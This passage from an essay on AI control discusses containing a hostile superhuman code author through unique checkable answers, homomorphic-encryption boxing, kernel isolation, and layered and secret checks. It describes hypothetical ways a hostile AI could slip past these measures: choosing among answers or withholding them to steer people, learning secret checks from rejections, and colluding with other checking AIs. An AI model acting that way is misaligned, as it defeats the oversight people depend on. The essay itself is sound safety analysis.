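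A stricter precaution is to leave the author no choice at all. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed asking an untrusted AI only for answers that are unique and that a machine can check, because otherwise it could influence people by choosing among several correct answers.

Many problems have more than one correct answer, but one can add conditions until only one is left. For instance, one can ask for the shortest proof of a theorem and break ties by alphabetical order. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano described how to get such an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. With the simple method, one asks whether there is a proof of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, then works out the proof bit by bit, starting with whether it begins with 0. A more efficient method uses random conditions to narrow down the possibilities and needs only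 about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

Applied to programs, this would make a hostile author much like an honest one who picks blindly, because the rule determines the program. A harmful program would then get through only if the rule happened to pick it. That is a large improvement, but a weak specification is still dangerous. If it requires only that the result not be negative, the shortest program that satisfies it may well be the one that always returns zero.

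A superhuman code author can also decline to answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* (2022) calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because an AI could withhold answers to steer people towards a dangerous plan. The post suggests deciding on all the questions in advance and always waiting for a fixed time, so that the speed of an answer reveals no information.

It is also unclear how much people could achieve with such restricted answers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* considers it clearly possible to obtain proofs, hardware designs and software that meets a specification, but doubts they would be enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* estimates that only two or three of its listed uses would be practical before AI far surpasses humans.

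### Isolation and unlike checks

Isolation limits what a program can do even if nobody knows what is in it. seL4's proofs already assume that user programs may be malicious, so people can put untrusted code in a compartment and rely on the kernel's proofs. They then need to trust the small kernel instead of every program that runs on it, provided that the hostile author did not write the kernel.

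Christiano's proposal went further and isolated the AI itself using *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting anything. The AI would run in encrypted form, and the system would decrypt its answer only if the answer passed an automatic check. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, nothing else the AI computed could have a detectable effect outside. However, the method is extremely slow, and the hardware that holds the secret key may leak it through a side channel.

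The proposal's goal was to obtain a provably friendly AI from a hostile one. One commenter objected that the proof methods they had in mind were meant to preserve the good intentions of trustworthy builders, and would not work on a finished mind supplied by a hostile superintelligence. Another replied that the superintelligence could find the proof itself, since checking it is easy, as long as people had a formal language for defining "friendly". So even with perfect isolation, the scheme depends on a specification that nobody knows how to write.

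Isolation is also least useful for the programs people want the most from. A sorting routine can run inside a sealed compartment, but an agent that negotiates contracts has to deal with parties outside it. Even a program that only gives advice affects the world through the people who follow that advice, and Yudkowsky points out that human operators are not secure systems.

The remaining precaution is to combine several checks that work in different ways, such as proofs, tests, a second specification and human review. Suppose each of three checks misses 10 percent of harmful programs, independently of the others. Together they miss one in a thousand, so the risk with an honest author falls a thousandfold. But a thousand of the million harmful programs in the earlier example still pass, and a hostile author who knows all three checks needs to find only one of those programs.

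Keeping some checks secret from the author helps. If a secret check detects only 20 percent of harmful programs and a hostile author submits ten, the chance that it detects at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A single clear case would make people re-examine everything else by that author. This protection comes from the risk of discovery, so it works best if the author expects to submit many programs and worst if one harmful program is enough for the author's purpose. The author may also learn what the secret check looks for by seeing which programs people reject.

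Using one AI system to check another adds the risk that the two might collude. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could work out, even without communicating, that both would gain by letting harmful designs through. He had raised a similar objection in the discussion of Christiano's second post. Christiano replied that the AIs in his scheme would have nothing to gain, because each would care most about its own immediate reward or punishment. This assumes that people can control what an AI wants, which is a large part of the original problem. A proof checker with a few hundred lines of code has no motives, but it can check only the proof. For help judging the specification, people have to ask other people or an AI system that might have motives of its own.
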